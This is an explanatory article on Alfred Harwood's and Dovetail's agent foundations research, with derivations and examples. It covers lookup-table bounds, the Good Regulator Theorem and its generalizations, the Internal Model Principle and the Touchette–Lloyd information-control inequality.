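# Alfred Harwood on selection theorems and the agent-like structure problem

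## What is the agent-like structure problem, and can behaviour alone settle it?

The agent-like structure problem is the question of whether a system that behaves like an agent must also have the internal parts of one, such as goals, a search for plans, and a world model, which is an internal representation of the environment that the system can use to predict it. A chess program might keep winning because it represents the board and looks ahead, but it could win just as often by using an enormous list of positions with a good move beside each, so its wins alone don't establish how it works inside. The problem belongs to agent foundations, the branch of AI safety research in which researchers try to define agents mathematically.

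Alfred Harwood works on the parts of the problem where proofs are possible. He is a physicist with a doctorate from University College London on feedback loops in quantum mechanics. According to Dovetail's *Contributors* page, he came to agent foundations in January 2024 through AI Safety Camp, where he joined a team under the independent researcher Alex Altair. The two now lead Dovetail, a small group that does purely mathematical research and runs a paid ten-week fellowship with money from ARIA, a British public research funder.

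### Behaviour and structure

A behavioural claim concerns only which outputs follow which inputs, while a structural claim concerns how the system produces them. Dovetail's *Behavior versus structure* compares x + x with 2x, which agree on every number although one adds and the other multiplies. Bubble sort and quicksort also return the same list, but bubble sort swaps neighbouring items until none are out of order, while quicksort splits the list around a chosen item and then sorts the two parts. Infinitely many programs compute any given computable function, so a behavioural fact alone does not determine the structure.

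A policy is a rule for choosing an action after each observation. "Take an umbrella if the sky is grey" is a policy, and so is "if the sky is grey, toss a coin to decide", since the rule may be random. Describing a system's policy doesn't specify what happens inside the system.

### From a loose question to a prize problem

In a short 2019 post, Scott Garrabrant asked the agent foundations community whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Garrabrant thought the question was badly specified and hoped that attempts to make the claim true would show what its terms should mean. The 2019 version also allowed the architecture to be in a program's history rather than in the program itself. A giant lookup table (a program that stores input-output pairs and answers by finding the matching entry) was therefore not an immediate counterexample, because perhaps only an agent could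 have found a table that behaves so well. This makes the conjecture hard to refute, but also less useful for finding out what is inside a particular program.

Two years later John Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, proposed a research programme around results of this kind. A selection theorem shows that systems selected for some behaviour or performance will have some further property, such as a world model. The selection process may be natural selection, the training of a machine-learning model, or the pressure to make a profit. The theorem need not mention the process and can just state a property of the best-performing systems, on the assumption that selection will find them. Wentworth's main illustration is the family of coherence theorems. These show that if no other betting strategy does at least as well as an agent's in every case and better in some, the agent acts as if it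 had a probability distribution and a utility function and maximised expected utility. They don't show that the agent stores a utility function anywhere.

Wentworth hoped such theorems would help mainly with understanding human values, and secondarily with detecting agents that training creates by accident. The programme drew interest but produced few results at first. When Thomas Kwa reviewed Wentworth's post a couple of years later, he had seen little research on selection theorems since it was written, and he wondered whether the field was ready for such research.

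Kwa had turned the agent-structure question into a prize problem, with $5,000 for a precise theorem and a proof. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) then set out what would count as a solution. It would have to show that if a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small portion of their possible states, then the system very probably contains a world model and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as the system's size or optimising power grows.

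Both parts of the conclusion, the search process and the world model, are claims about a system's internal structure. By a search process, Wentworth means a subsystem that takes a problem from a fairly broad range and returns a plan, and that doesn't interact with the rest of the system in any other way. Scoring every possible action is one crude way to do this. The world model, likewise, takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. Results that establish only behavioural equivalence do not count, and Wentworth rejects both the standard coherence theorems and the Good Regulator Theorem, an older result about control and modelling, for this reason. An environment without hidden state is also too simple to qualify. Disproofs face a higher bar than proofs, because a proof may use any one framework that plausibly fits the real world, while a disproof has to rule out all of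 them.

Alex Flint raised a good objection to the demand for separate parts in a comment on Wentworth's 2022 post. He described an agent that starts with a plan, then repeatedly samples a batch of candidate world models, scores each by how well it fits the data, and adjusts the plan slightly for each model, giving more weight to those that score better. In the long run this should reach the same plan as an agent that first works out what the world is like and then plans, yet its memory never holds a world model that represents its overall beliefs. Flint argued that for any agent that separates modelling from planning, there is another that doesn't and performs equally well, though it will generally need more computation. If so, good performance alone does not guarantee that an agent has separate parts. Flint added that a proof that the most efficient version must separate the two would be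 very interesting, and later work moves in this direction by adding some limit on resources to the behavioural premise.

Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, makes that move with program length. A policy and an environment take turns, with the environment sending an observation and the policy answering with an action. The proposal is to run every policy in one class against every environment in another, score the results, and discard the policies that score badly. The environments have to be varied. If they were all mazes without loops, a policy that kept to the left-hand wall would always get out, which would show nothing interesting about agency. The next step is to ask whether the remaining policies have agent structure, which for Altair means a world model, a planning module and a representation of values.

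Some policies that perform well will not have agent-like structure. For any policy that performs well, there could be a table that matches it, with a row for each sequence of observations. But such a table would be very long. Even with only two possible observations per step, fifty steps give about a million billion sequences. Altair therefore proposes an upper limit on the length of a policy's description, loose enough to allow at least one real agent. Ideally, a formula would give the least amount of agent structure a policy can have, based on its length, running time and performance. Altair says this is not yet even a conjecture, because nobody has defined "amount of agent structure". Altair would be equally excited by a proof that well-performing policies can lack such structure altogether. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* gives a practical reason to agree, because such a proof would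 mean that reliable, capable systems can exist without the structure that makes agents dangerous.

### How many correct answers rule out a table

In the February 2025 post *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Harwood makes precise one small part of Altair's programme, the claim that a length limit excludes lookup tables. The result is modest, as Harwood says, but it is a complete selection theorem with every step shown.

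It needs one idea from information theory, entropy, and Harwood's later results need a second, mutual information. Entropy is Shannon's measure, in bits, of how spread out a probability distribution is. It is the average of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of each outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits. Mutual information is the number of bits by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average. A fair die has an entropy of about 2.58 bits. Learning only whether the roll was odd or even leaves three equally likely numbers, or about 1.58 bits, so the roll and its parity share 1 bit of mutual information.

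Suppose a black box takes strings as input and returns strings, and every output so far has matched some function f. These observations alone cannot rule out a lookup table, because a table can reproduce any finite set of input-output pairs. Knowing the length of the box's program can help rule one out. A program that computes x + 1 stays the same length however many strings it is tested on and however long they are, whereas a table must grow with every new pair.

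The main task is to find the shortest possible table. A naive table for a hundred inputs of a billion bits each, with outputs of the same size, takes at least 200 billion bits. Harwood allows a much shorter table that replaces each distinct string with a short codeword. A small encoder turns inputs into codewords, and a small decoder turns codewords into outputs. The program still has a row for each input-output pair, so Harwood counts it as a table.

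With N pairs, the table has 2N cells. If string i appears in kᵢ cells and its codeword is ℓᵢ bits long, the table's length is the sum of kᵢℓᵢ over all the distinct strings. The codewords cannot all be very short, because they are stored end to end in memory and the program must be able to separate them. Under the Kraft–McMillan inequality, the sum of 2^(−ℓᵢ) is at most 1 for any code that can be decoded unambiguously. A one-bit codeword adds 1/2 to this sum and a three-bit codeword adds 1/8, so shortening one codeword leaves less room for the others. The shortest table brings the sum to exactly 1 and gives the shortest codewords to the strings that fill the most cells.

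Harwood finds the best split with Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for minimising one quantity while holding another fixed. At the minimum, kᵢ is proportional to 2^(−ℓᵢ). The kᵢ add up to 2N and the budget shares add up to 1, so 2^(−ℓᵢ) = kᵢ/2N, which gives

ℓᵢ = log₂(2N/kᵢ).

Adding up all the cells gives a minimum length of

Σ kᵢ log₂(2N/kᵢ) = 2N × H,

where H is the entropy of the entry in a cell picked at random. Real codewords come in whole numbers of bits, which can only make the table longer.

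For example, the formula can be applied to a table that labels the numbers 1 to 4 as odd or even, which has eight cells. Each number fills one cell and needs log₂ 8 = 3 bits, while "odd" and "even" fill two cells each and need log₂ 4 = 2 bits per cell. The total is 12 + 8 = 20 bits, or eight cells at an entropy of 2.5 bits per cell. If the four outputs had all been different, the table would have needed 24 bits. So a tester who wants to rule out a table quickly should pick inputs that lead to many different outputs, as Harwood recommends.

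Harwood's example is a function that copies its input and appends a thousand zeros. The program in the box is a million bits long, and the tester avoids inputs that end in a thousand zeros, so that no string appears twice in the table. Every kᵢ is then 1, and the table needs 2N log₂(2N) bits. This reaches a million when 2N is about 63,000, so roughly 31,500 correct answers rule out a table. For a program of 10,000 bits, 502 correct answers are enough, because 502 pairs fill 1,004 cells at just under 10 bits each, or 10,011 bits in all. A table of 501 pairs would still fit.

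Harwood calls this a hard bound, which is slightly too strong. The derivation uses one code for the whole table. A search routine that keeps track of which column it is reading could use separate codes for inputs and outputs, which saves one bit per cell if no string occurs in both columns. It then takes 550 pairs to rule out a lookup table in the 10,000-bit program, and sorting the rows would save more space still. The bound also ignores the length of the encoder, the decoder and the search routine, which for a real table could be very large. For the hundred inputs of a billion bits each, the codewords for inputs and outputs come to only about 1,530 bits if all the strings are distinct, but the program still needs a decoder that turns codewords back into billion-bit strings. The exact threshold therefore depends on the table's format, but tables in any format must grow with the number of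 pairs, as long as the encoder and decoder don't compute any part of the function themselves.

Passing the test proves little about the program's structure. The program might compute some other function that agrees with f on the inputs tried so far. It also need not be an agent; a program that appends zeros, for example, is not one. Harwood describes the result as a very weak selection theorem: if a short program gives a long run of correct answers, it is not a lookup table. This conclusion relies on a structural premise, the program's length, as well as on its behaviour.

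### Objections to the line between tables and computation

One commenter on *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* called the distinction between lookup tables and other programs somewhat arbitrary, given that Harwood lets the table use an encoder and a decoder. The commenter argued that programs lie on a spectrum, and that many would first compute something simple, such as the remainder of x on division by some number, and then look up the rest. Harwood agreed that there is a spectrum but defended the distinction. In a table, even a compressed one, one can point to the row for a particular input and its output. Taking a remainder doesn't qualify as an encoding, because many inputs then share the same row. Harwood's example of such a hybrid uses the function that squares the last digit of a whole number. A program can find the last digit by arithmetic and then look up its square in a table of ten entries.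 This program is short and correct for every input, and Harwood is willing to say that it "actually computes" the function, because the arithmetic step captures something true about the function.

The same commenter offered a harder case, a program that can check an answer but can find one only by trying every candidate. Harwood replied that to check whether y equals f(x), the program must already have worked out f(x). That seems wrong, because a program can find the square root of 1,764 by squaring 1, 2, 3 and so on until it reaches 42, without working out the root any other way. The case isn't a counterexample to the theorem, though, because this program has no rows and the theorem doesn't require everything other than a table to compute its answers directly.

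Another reader asked about a table that scrambles or shortens its input before looking it up, for instance with a hash function, which maps inputs of any size onto a fixed range. Such a table gives some answer to every input. Harwood conceded that the post had tacitly assumed that a table returns an error, or at least a wrong answer, outside its stored range. The reader suggested counting distinct outputs instead of tested inputs, and Harwood agreed that the number of distinct outputs limits any attempt to exclude tables from every part of a program. For example, the last-digit function has only ten possible outputs, so no number of tests will show that a program for it contains no table.

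The most far-reaching objection, from a third line of comment, was that the distinction between tables and algorithms may not matter. For most practical purposes, it held, calculating a function is a very good way of compressing its table. Nearly all real programs mix the two, and for predicting what a black box will do, whether it uses a table or an algorithm is almost never as important as which algorithm it uses. Harwood agreed that if two programs give the same output on every conceivable input, little of interest separates them. But a finite table can hold only finitely many answers, so when there are more possible inputs than the program could store, the table and the true function must differ on some input. Harwood thinks most interesting systems are like this, including people and large language models, since neither could contain an entry for everything they might meet. Harwood ended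 the exchange seeing no substantive disagreement. The commenter's narrower point stands, because excluding tables still leaves a vast range of algorithms, and distinguishing an agent from a harmless calculator depends on the differences among them.

In the same exchange, Harwood says the agent-like structure problem matters because someone who knows that a program has the structure of an agent knows something about what it will do where nobody has tested it. Suppose two AI systems are trained in one environment, and one learns to compute the best strategy while the other learns a table of it. They score identically, so an evaluator who looks only at scores has no grounds for treating them differently. In a new environment they may behave differently, and someone who knew their structure could have predicted that. Developers could also use the link between behaviour and structure at an earlier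 stage. If selecting for a certain behaviour tends to produce agents, they can decline to select for it, even when the behaviour is benign everywhere they have looked, because an agent may be dangerous elsewhere.

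## Does good regulation require a model of the system?

A theorem from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, seems to settle part of the agent-like structure problem. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of what it regulates. They concluded that model-making had gone "from optional to compulsory", so engineers could start by building a model without worrying that the work would be wasted, and that the theorem would give brain science a theoretical basis. Their paper has more than 1,700 citations. Harwood found the paper hard to read and its claims misleading, and in November 2024 he published *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* to work out what the theorem proves.

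### What the 1970 theorem proves

The theorem concerns three random variables: the state S of a system, the regulator's response R, and the outcome Z. The regulator receives the exact value of S and responds according to a policy P(R|S). The state and the response together determine the outcome, so Z = ψ(R, S) for some function ψ. In Harwood's example, S is the temperature outside, R is a thermostat's choice to heat or cool, and Z is the temperature of the room.

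To count as good, a regulator must make the entropy of Z as low as any policy can, and its policy must contain no needless randomness. If two responses to the same state lead to the same outcome, a good regulator always gives the same one instead of choosing between them at random. Neither criterion requires the outcome to be desirable. Harwood borrows an example from Daniel Scholten, who wrote a primer on the theorem: a thermostat that almost always brings a room to 350°F has a very low outcome entropy, but makes the room uninhabitable. Harwood therefore treats low entropy as often necessary for a useful regulator, but not sufficient.

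The conclusion is that a good regulator's response is a deterministic function of S, so every probability P(r|s) is either 0 or 1.

The proof uses the fact that moving probability from one outcome to another that is at least as likely lowers the entropy. If the first outcome has probability q and the second has probability p, then after a small amount δ has moved, the entropy is changing at a rate of log₂((q − δ)/(p + δ)), which is negative. So if a regulator sometimes brings about one outcome and sometimes another in the same state, it could lower the entropy by always bringing about whichever of the two is more likely overall, which means its policy wasn't optimal. Under an optimal policy, then, each state leads to a single outcome. The regulator may still choose at random between responses that lead to that outcome, but the second criterion excludes this.

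Harwood's worked example has three equally likely states. In state s₁, response r₁ leads to outcome z₁ and response r₂ leads to a different outcome. Suppose the regulator tosses a coin between r₁ and r₂ in s₁, and gets z₁ in both of the other states. Then z₁ has a probability of 5/6 and the other outcome has 1/6, which gives an entropy of

5/6 × log₂(6/5) + 1/6 × log₂ 6 ≈ 0.65 bits.

If the regulator always responds to s₁ with r₁, z₁ becomes certain and the entropy falls to 0. In state s₂, r₂ and r₃ both lead to z₁. A regulator that chooses randomly between them also reaches an entropy of 0, and only the second criterion rules it out.

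Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its responses are the system's states passed through a mapping. But the mapping may be constant. If one response leads to z₁ in every state, a regulator that always gives that response meets both criteria, and its response carries no information about S. Harwood doesn't think it makes sense to call this regulator a model of S. He regards the theorem as a neat result about entropy and random variables, but thinks we can learn little about models from it alone. The theorem also doesn't establish how much information a regulator needs, which is the subject of the Touchette–Lloyd theorem.

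The 1970 paper's title is too strong, as Conant and Ashby themselves acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models of their systems. They set these aside as unnecessarily complex. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) draws on the idea of defining a model by matching structure, but finds the theorem of little immediate use for neural networks, partly because its premises are very unlikely to hold in the real world.

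### When the regulator has only partial information

One of those premises is that the regulator receives S in full. If the system is a string of ten bits and the regulator receives only the first five, the 1970 theorem doesn't apply. Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (January 2025) removes this restriction by giving the regulator an input X that may leave it uncertain about S. The paper also allows some randomness in how the outcome depends on S and R. The posterior P(S|X), the probability of each system state given the input, describes what X reveals about the system.

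Wentworth had already proved a theorem for partial information, but with expected utility as the goal instead of low entropy. For an input x, the best response r maximises

Σ P(s|x) × U(r, s),

where U(r, s) is the expected utility of responding with r in state s, and the sum runs over all states. The input affects this sum only through the posterior. Two inputs with the same posterior therefore pose the same problem, and a regulator without needless variation responds to both in the same way. Suppose X is a weather forecast that may be in English or French, and the choice of language has nothing to do with the weather. "Rain" and "pluie" then give the same posterior, and the regulator should treat them alike.

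Wentworth was not sure that this holds for entropy. A regulator can maximise expected utility one input at a time, but entropy depends on the whole distribution of outcomes. Suppose two inputs are equally likely, and after either one the regulator can guarantee outcome z₁ or outcome z₂. Either choice leaves no uncertainty about the outcome once the input is known. But if the regulator produces z₁ after one input and z₂ after the other, the overall entropy is 1 bit. The best response to one input therefore depends on the response to the other, which reminded Wentworth of problems in embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they act on.

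Harwood's proof gets round this by comparing whole policies. Suppose that after input x₁ the regulator responds with r₁ with probability q and with r₂ otherwise. Let A be the overall distribution of outcomes if it always gave r₁ after x₁ and left the rest of its policy alone, and let B be the distribution if it always gave r₂. The actual distribution is the mixture qA + (1 − q)B. Entropy is concave, which means that a mixture has at least the average entropy of its parts, and strictly more if the parts differ. There are four cases:

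- If A has the lower entropy, the regulator does best by always giving r₁.
- If B has the lower entropy, it does best by always giving r₂.
- If A and B have equal entropy but are different distributions, either response on its own does better than any mixture.
- If A and B are the same distribution, the coin toss makes no difference, and the second criterion excludes it.

A good regulator therefore never randomises. Both A and B already include the responses to all the other inputs, so the interaction that worried Wentworth is not a problem here. In the three-state example, the entropy is 0 bits for A and about 0.92 bits for B. A fair coin toss between them gives 0.65 bits, more than their average of 0.46 and much more than A alone.

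The last step is to show that the regulator's response depends only on the posterior. Suppose x₁ and x₂ have the same posterior, but the regulator responds to the first with r₁ and to the second with r₂. Because X affects the outcome only through S and R, each response has the same consequences after either input. The two inputs can therefore be treated as one, with their probabilities added together. Given this merged input, the regulator randomises between r₁ and r₂ in proportion to how often x₁ and x₂ occur, so the four cases apply again. Either the regulator could lower the entropy by always choosing one response, or using both responses achieves nothing.

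In the second situation Harwood rejects the policy as unnecessarily complex. This stretches the original criterion a little. A regulator that gives r₁ after x₁ and r₂ after x₂ is deterministic, so the criterion now has to exclude unnecessary distinctions between inputs as well as unnecessary randomness. Under this broader criterion, a good regulator behaves exactly like one that calculates the posterior from X and responds only to the posterior.

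Harwood stresses that the 1970 theorem, Wentworth's expected-utility version and his own generalization are all behavioural, meaning they establish only what a regulator behaves like. A lookup table that lists the right response to each input would satisfy all three without calculating any probabilities.

### When a regulator has to store the posterior

Wentworth also proved a stronger version, often called the Gooder Regulator Theorem, which does support a conclusion about something inside the regulator. It adds an information bottleneck. The regulator first receives X and stores a record of it, M. Later it receives a second input, Y, and has to respond using only M and Y. Y determines the regulator's task, so the regulator has to store M before it receives the information about what M is for.

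The theorem assumes that the tasks are varied enough that, for any two different posteriors over S, at least one value of Y requires different responses. It also assumes that M holds no more information than the best policy requires. M is then equivalent to the posterior, meaning that two values of X produce the same record exactly when they give the same posterior. Different posteriors must produce different records, or the regulator would respond identically to both on some task where it should not. Inputs with the same posterior must share a record because M would otherwise contain a distinction that no task requires.

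For example, suppose S is whether it will rain tomorrow, X is today's weather data, and Y is the price of a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. The best policy is to buy the ticket whenever the probability of rain is higher than the price in pounds. If the price were always 50p, one bit of memory would be enough. But if the price can be anything up to £1, the regulator must record a 60% chance of rain differently from a 70% chance, because at 65p it should buy only in the second case. The record has to determine the probability of rain, but it doesn't have to contain anything else from the data.

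This is closer to a structural claim than anything in the other versions, though the theorem assumes some of that structure by requiring M to be a distinct store through which all the information from X passes. It also doesn't specify how the regulator works out what to store or how it uses the record, so one lookup table could turn X into M and another could turn M and Y into a response. Wentworth expects the result to apply to most neural network architectures in practice, with the training data as X and the trained weights as M, but each would need a careful set-up. The second condition, that the weights hold as little information as possible, is a real restriction because ordinary training doesn't guarantee it.

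### Does the theorem apply to thermostats?

Richard Kennaway objected to the thermostat illustration in a comment on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*. An ordinary room thermostat measures the temperature of the room (Z in Harwood's description), not the weather outside (S), and its response then changes the room's temperature. The causal diagram therefore has a loop between R and Z and no arrow from S to R. Kennaway concluded that the theorem doesn't cover thermostats or any other system that senses the variable it controls.

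Harwood replied that causal diagrams of this type cannot contain loops, and that he had meant the diagram to represent a thermostat over a single time step. To represent feedback, one could unroll the loop by joining several copies of the diagram, with separate variables for the temperature and the controller at each step. Kennaway didn't accept this, because a room thermostat works in continuous time and the causal relationships in an unrolled diagram may depend on the length of the step. He also pointed to precision temperature controllers, which adjust the heat according to the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. These controllers sense only the temperature and show no sign of containing a model. Another commenter answered that the theorem is about optimal regulators, and that these controllers are generally not optimal.

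Conant and Ashby had considered regulators that respond to errors, but had a low opinion of them because such a regulator can act only after the outcome has started to go wrong, so some variation always remains. In their example, if a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but nerves in the skin ordinarily register cold air before the blood has cooled. Conant and Ashby concentrated on this second kind of regulation, which responds to the cause of a disturbance, though they believed much of their argument also applied to the first.

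Kennaway is right that a working thermostat doesn't fit the diagram Harwood used. The 2025 generalization can describe one step of a thermostat's operation, if X is the current reading, S is the condition of the room and the weather, and Z is the temperature a moment later. But the proof assumes fixed input probabilities. In a feedback loop, the thermostat's earlier responses affect its later readings, so a policy that is best for each step separately isn't necessarily best over a whole day.

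The dispute continued under *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, where a reader listed six problems with the set-up and asked for a practical example. Harwood answered that it was a toy model and that he couldn't think of an example that would address all six. He said he was interested in optimization, which often requires low entropy, and not in building better thermostats. A thermostat that leaves a room anywhere between −25°C and 75°C, with equal probability, averages 25°C, but one that keeps the room close to 25°C is better. The reader correctly pointed out that a thermostat could hold a room just as steadily at 40°C and still be a bad one, which is the same limitation that Scholten's overheated room illustrates. For systems that run in continuous time, Harwood referred the reader to a different result, the Internal Model Principle.

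### Models in systems with feedback

Harwood also wrote an explainer of that result, *The Internal Model Principle*, during a Dovetail fellowship. It covers an abstract version by the control theorist Wonham, in which a controller and its environment evolve together in discrete steps without randomness; a separate version uses differential equations. The theorem assumes that the pair stays within a set of good states, where the controller has no error to correct, so its next state depends only on its present one. A further condition is that two joint states count as the same if they lead to the same sequence of controller states forever. If two joint states share a controller state, the controller goes through the same sequence from either, so they count as the same. Each controller state therefore corresponds to exactly one joint state. The controller models its environment in the sense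 that anyone who knows the joint dynamics can follow the environment by watching the controller alone.

Harwood hoped to turn the principle into a selection theorem for world models, but *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle* (May 2025) explains why it falls short. Two accurate clocks in different towns satisfy the principle's conditions, so each counts as a model of the other, even though moving the hands of one doesn't affect the other. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Imran Thobani (2024) describes a radioactive rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate every hour. The first wave either throws the rock far up the beach or drags it to the seabed, and it stays there. The rock's position records which kind of wave came first, and its declining radioactivity shows how many hours have passed. Together these determine whether the current wave is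 high or low, so the rock counts as a model of the sea, although it controls nothing. Thobani argues that both the principle and the Good Regulator Theorem define an internal model far too permissively to show that agents need one.

Harwood notes that good regulators respond to a random environment but need not represent how it changes over time. Controllers that satisfy the Internal Model Principle do track those changes, but only by running in parallel with an environment that contains no randomness. He would like a theorem that combines the two results.

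*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach that allows both feedback and partial observation. Baltieri's *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) has a related result, but requires the controller to observe the whole system it controls. In Virgo and colleagues' theorem, an agent acts, receives a sensor reading and updates its internal state, again without randomness. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states that it and its environment never leave once they are in it.

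Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs. For each internal state of the agent, the observer lists the environment states that go with it in the set and treats these as the states the agent believes are possible. For the beliefs to change sensibly, the new list after each action and reading must include every environment state that the old list and the new reading leave open. It may include others, since the agent is allowed to forget. The lists always meet this requirement because, by definition, a good regulator and its environment never leave the set, so whatever state the environment moves to must be on the list for the agent's new state.

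For example, a thermostat switches the heating on at 20°C and off at 22°C, and the room warms by a degree per step with the heating on and cools by a degree per step with it off. The temperature repeats the cycle 20, 21, 22, 21, 20. When the heating is on, the observer can attribute to the thermostat the belief that the room is at 20 or 21°C, and when it is off, the belief that the room is at 21 or 22°C. If the heating is on and the next reading is 22°C, the thermostat switches off, and the belief now attributed to it allows for 22°C. The thermostat senses only the temperature it controls, so this theorem covers the case that Kennaway found missing from the older one.

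A drawback is that the model is now partly the observer's. The theorem also holds in reverse, since any agent that an observer can interpret as having beliefs that always fall within its goals is a good regulator. The theorem is therefore close to a translation between two descriptions of the same behaviour, and it doesn't identify a component that does the modelling. Some of the models are also trivial. A doorstop regulates a door successfully, so an observer can attribute beliefs to it, but it has only one internal state and its beliefs never change, unlike those of a detective who uses evidence to rule out suspects one by one. For this reason Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer should always begin by building a model. They suggest that the difference between the doorstop and the detective is how closely an agent's internal state is intertwined with its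 environment, but they don't yet have a precise account of what that means.

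## Does reducing uncertainty require information about the environment?

Unlike the Good Regulator Theorem, the Touchette–Lloyd theorem quantifies the information that a policy needs. If a policy lowers the entropy of its environment by k bits more than any policy could without observing the environment, then its actions must share at least k bits of mutual information with the environment's state.

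Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved the theorem while studying how much control a given amount of information makes possible. Their paper *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000) treated the controller, the system and their surroundings as one closed whole with constant total entropy. The more direct proof below comes from their 2004 paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. Dovetail reinterpreted the inequality as a selection theorem in an introductory post in December 2025 and a sequel, *Proof Explained*. Someone who sees how far a policy has reduced entropy can use the inequality to infer how much information the policy must have used.

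### Blind and sighted policies

The theorem covers a single step. X is the state of the environment before the policy acts, A is the action, and Y is the state afterwards. The policy is P(A|X), and the dynamics, P(Y|X, A), give the probability of each final state given the initial state and action. The policy's entropy reduction is H(X) − H(Y), where H is entropy.

A blind policy acts independently of the environment's state, so I(X;A), the mutual information between state and action, is 0. Such a policy may always take the same action or choose by tossing a coin. A sighted policy's actions depend on the state, so I(X;A) is positive. Control theorists call these open-loop and closed-loop control.

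Reducing entropy does not always require information about the environment. A hand brake, which Touchette and Lloyd mention as a blind controller, brings a car to rest whatever its speed was, so the entropy of the speed falls to 0 even if nobody has looked at the speedometer. The environment's dynamics can also reduce entropy regardless of the policy. If they turn every five-bit string into 00000, up to 5 bits of entropy disappear.

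Dovetail compares earplugs with noise-cancelling headphones. Earplugs muffle sound without responding to it, while the headphones detect incoming sound and play its inverse. To infer that something is using information, one therefore has to subtract the reduction in uncertainty that a blind policy could have achieved.

### The inequality and its proof

Let B be the largest entropy reduction that any blind policy can achieve, starting from any distribution of initial states. The theorem is

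H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A).

The proof looks at one action at a time. A thermostat that heats only cold rooms has the same effect in those rooms as a heater that is always on. In general, when a sighted policy takes an action a, the initial states have the distribution P(X|a), which Bayes' rule gives. A blind policy that always took a would produce exactly the same outcomes from that distribution. Its entropy reduction cannot exceed B, so

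H(Y|a) ≥ H(X|a) − B.

This holds for every action. Averaging over the actions, weighted by how often the policy takes each one, gives

H(Y|A) ≥ H(X|A) − B,

where H(X|A) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once the action is known. Knowing the action cannot raise the entropy of Y on average, so H(Y) is at least H(Y|A), and therefore at least H(X|A) − B. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives

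H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + H(X) − H(X|A),

and H(X) − H(X|A) is the mutual information I(X;A).

No general bound of this form can be tighter, because some controllers reach it exactly. Touchette and Lloyd's example is a controller that can either leave a random bit alone or flip it. Neither action reduces entropy by itself, so B is 0. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a controller that reads it and flips it only when it is 1 uses 1 bit of information to remove 1 bit of entropy, because the bit always ends up as 0. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, the controller gathers about 0.53 bits of information and removes about 0.53 bits of entropy.

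This one-for-one limit depends on measuring optimization by entropy reduction. Wentworth had conjectured a similar limit for another measure, how many bits of an arbitrary goal a system can write into an outcome, but the conjecture was false. In a counterexample, a channel carries a million-bit message only if the sender also supplies a random 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess the password almost never gets a message through, so learning those 50 bits lets the sender transmit about a million more.

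### A guessing game with five bits

Dovetail's main example is a game in which a computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random and the player enters a string of their own. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible.

A blind player should enter any string except 00000. If they always enter 11111, the output is 00000 when the computer picks either 00000 or 11111, and the entropy falls from 5 bits to about 4.94. A player who can see some of the computer's string does better by copying those bits and filling in the rest with 1s.

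Applying the theorem requires knowing B. A player who always enters 11111 merges two states, 00000 and 11111, and leaves the other 30 unchanged. The entropy reduction is therefore the probability that the computer picks one of those two, multiplied by the uncertainty about which one it is. This is greatest, at 1 bit, when the computer picks only between those two, with equal probability. The game treats every string except 00000 alike, and random guessing cannot improve on the best single guess, so B is 1 bit.

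| Bits the player sees | Final entropy | Entropy reduction | Least information implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

The player's actions share as many bits with the computer's string as the player can see, so the inequality holds in every row, but it is often weak. An observer who sees the entropy fall from 5 bits to 2.83 can infer only 1.17 bits of information, although the player has 4. A player who sees three bits doesn't reduce the entropy by more than the blind maximum.

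The table also shows that the theorem limits the total benefit of information, not the benefit of each additional bit. The fifth bit alone lowers the final entropy by 2.83 bits, because with only four bits the player still guesses wrongly half the time. Touchette and Lloyd's description of feedback control as "essentially a zero sum game" is easy to misread as a limit on each bit.

An observer can get a better estimate by changing the inputs. Suppose the computer picks only strings that end in 1, so the initial entropy is 4 bits. The player who sees four bits and fills in a 1 is now always right, and the final entropy is 0. This 4-bit reduction implies at least 3 bits of information. The observer can also use H(Y|A) in place of H(Y), as in the middle of the proof. This gives just over 3 bits for the original inputs, but it requires knowing which actions the player took, and an observer who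 knows that can probably calculate the mutual information directly.

The remaining gap can close if, after a wrong guess, the computer outputs one of the 31 other strings at random instead of the string it picked. A blind player then can't reduce entropy from any starting distribution, so B is 0. With all 32 strings as inputs, the entropy reduction by a player who sees four bits now implies about 1.52 bits of information. With only the strings that end in 1, the reduction is again 4 bits, and it now implies all 4 bits of the player's information.

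Chaotic systems pose a similar problem, because small uncertainties about their state keep growing. Touchette and Lloyd consider a controller that can make only small changes to such a system. If each step doubles the range in which the state might lie, the controller needs at least 1 bit of information per step, such as which half of the range the state is in, to stop the uncertainty from growing. A blind controller cannot do this, so even holding entropy constant is evidence that a controller has information about the system's state.

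### Why the baseline covers every starting distribution

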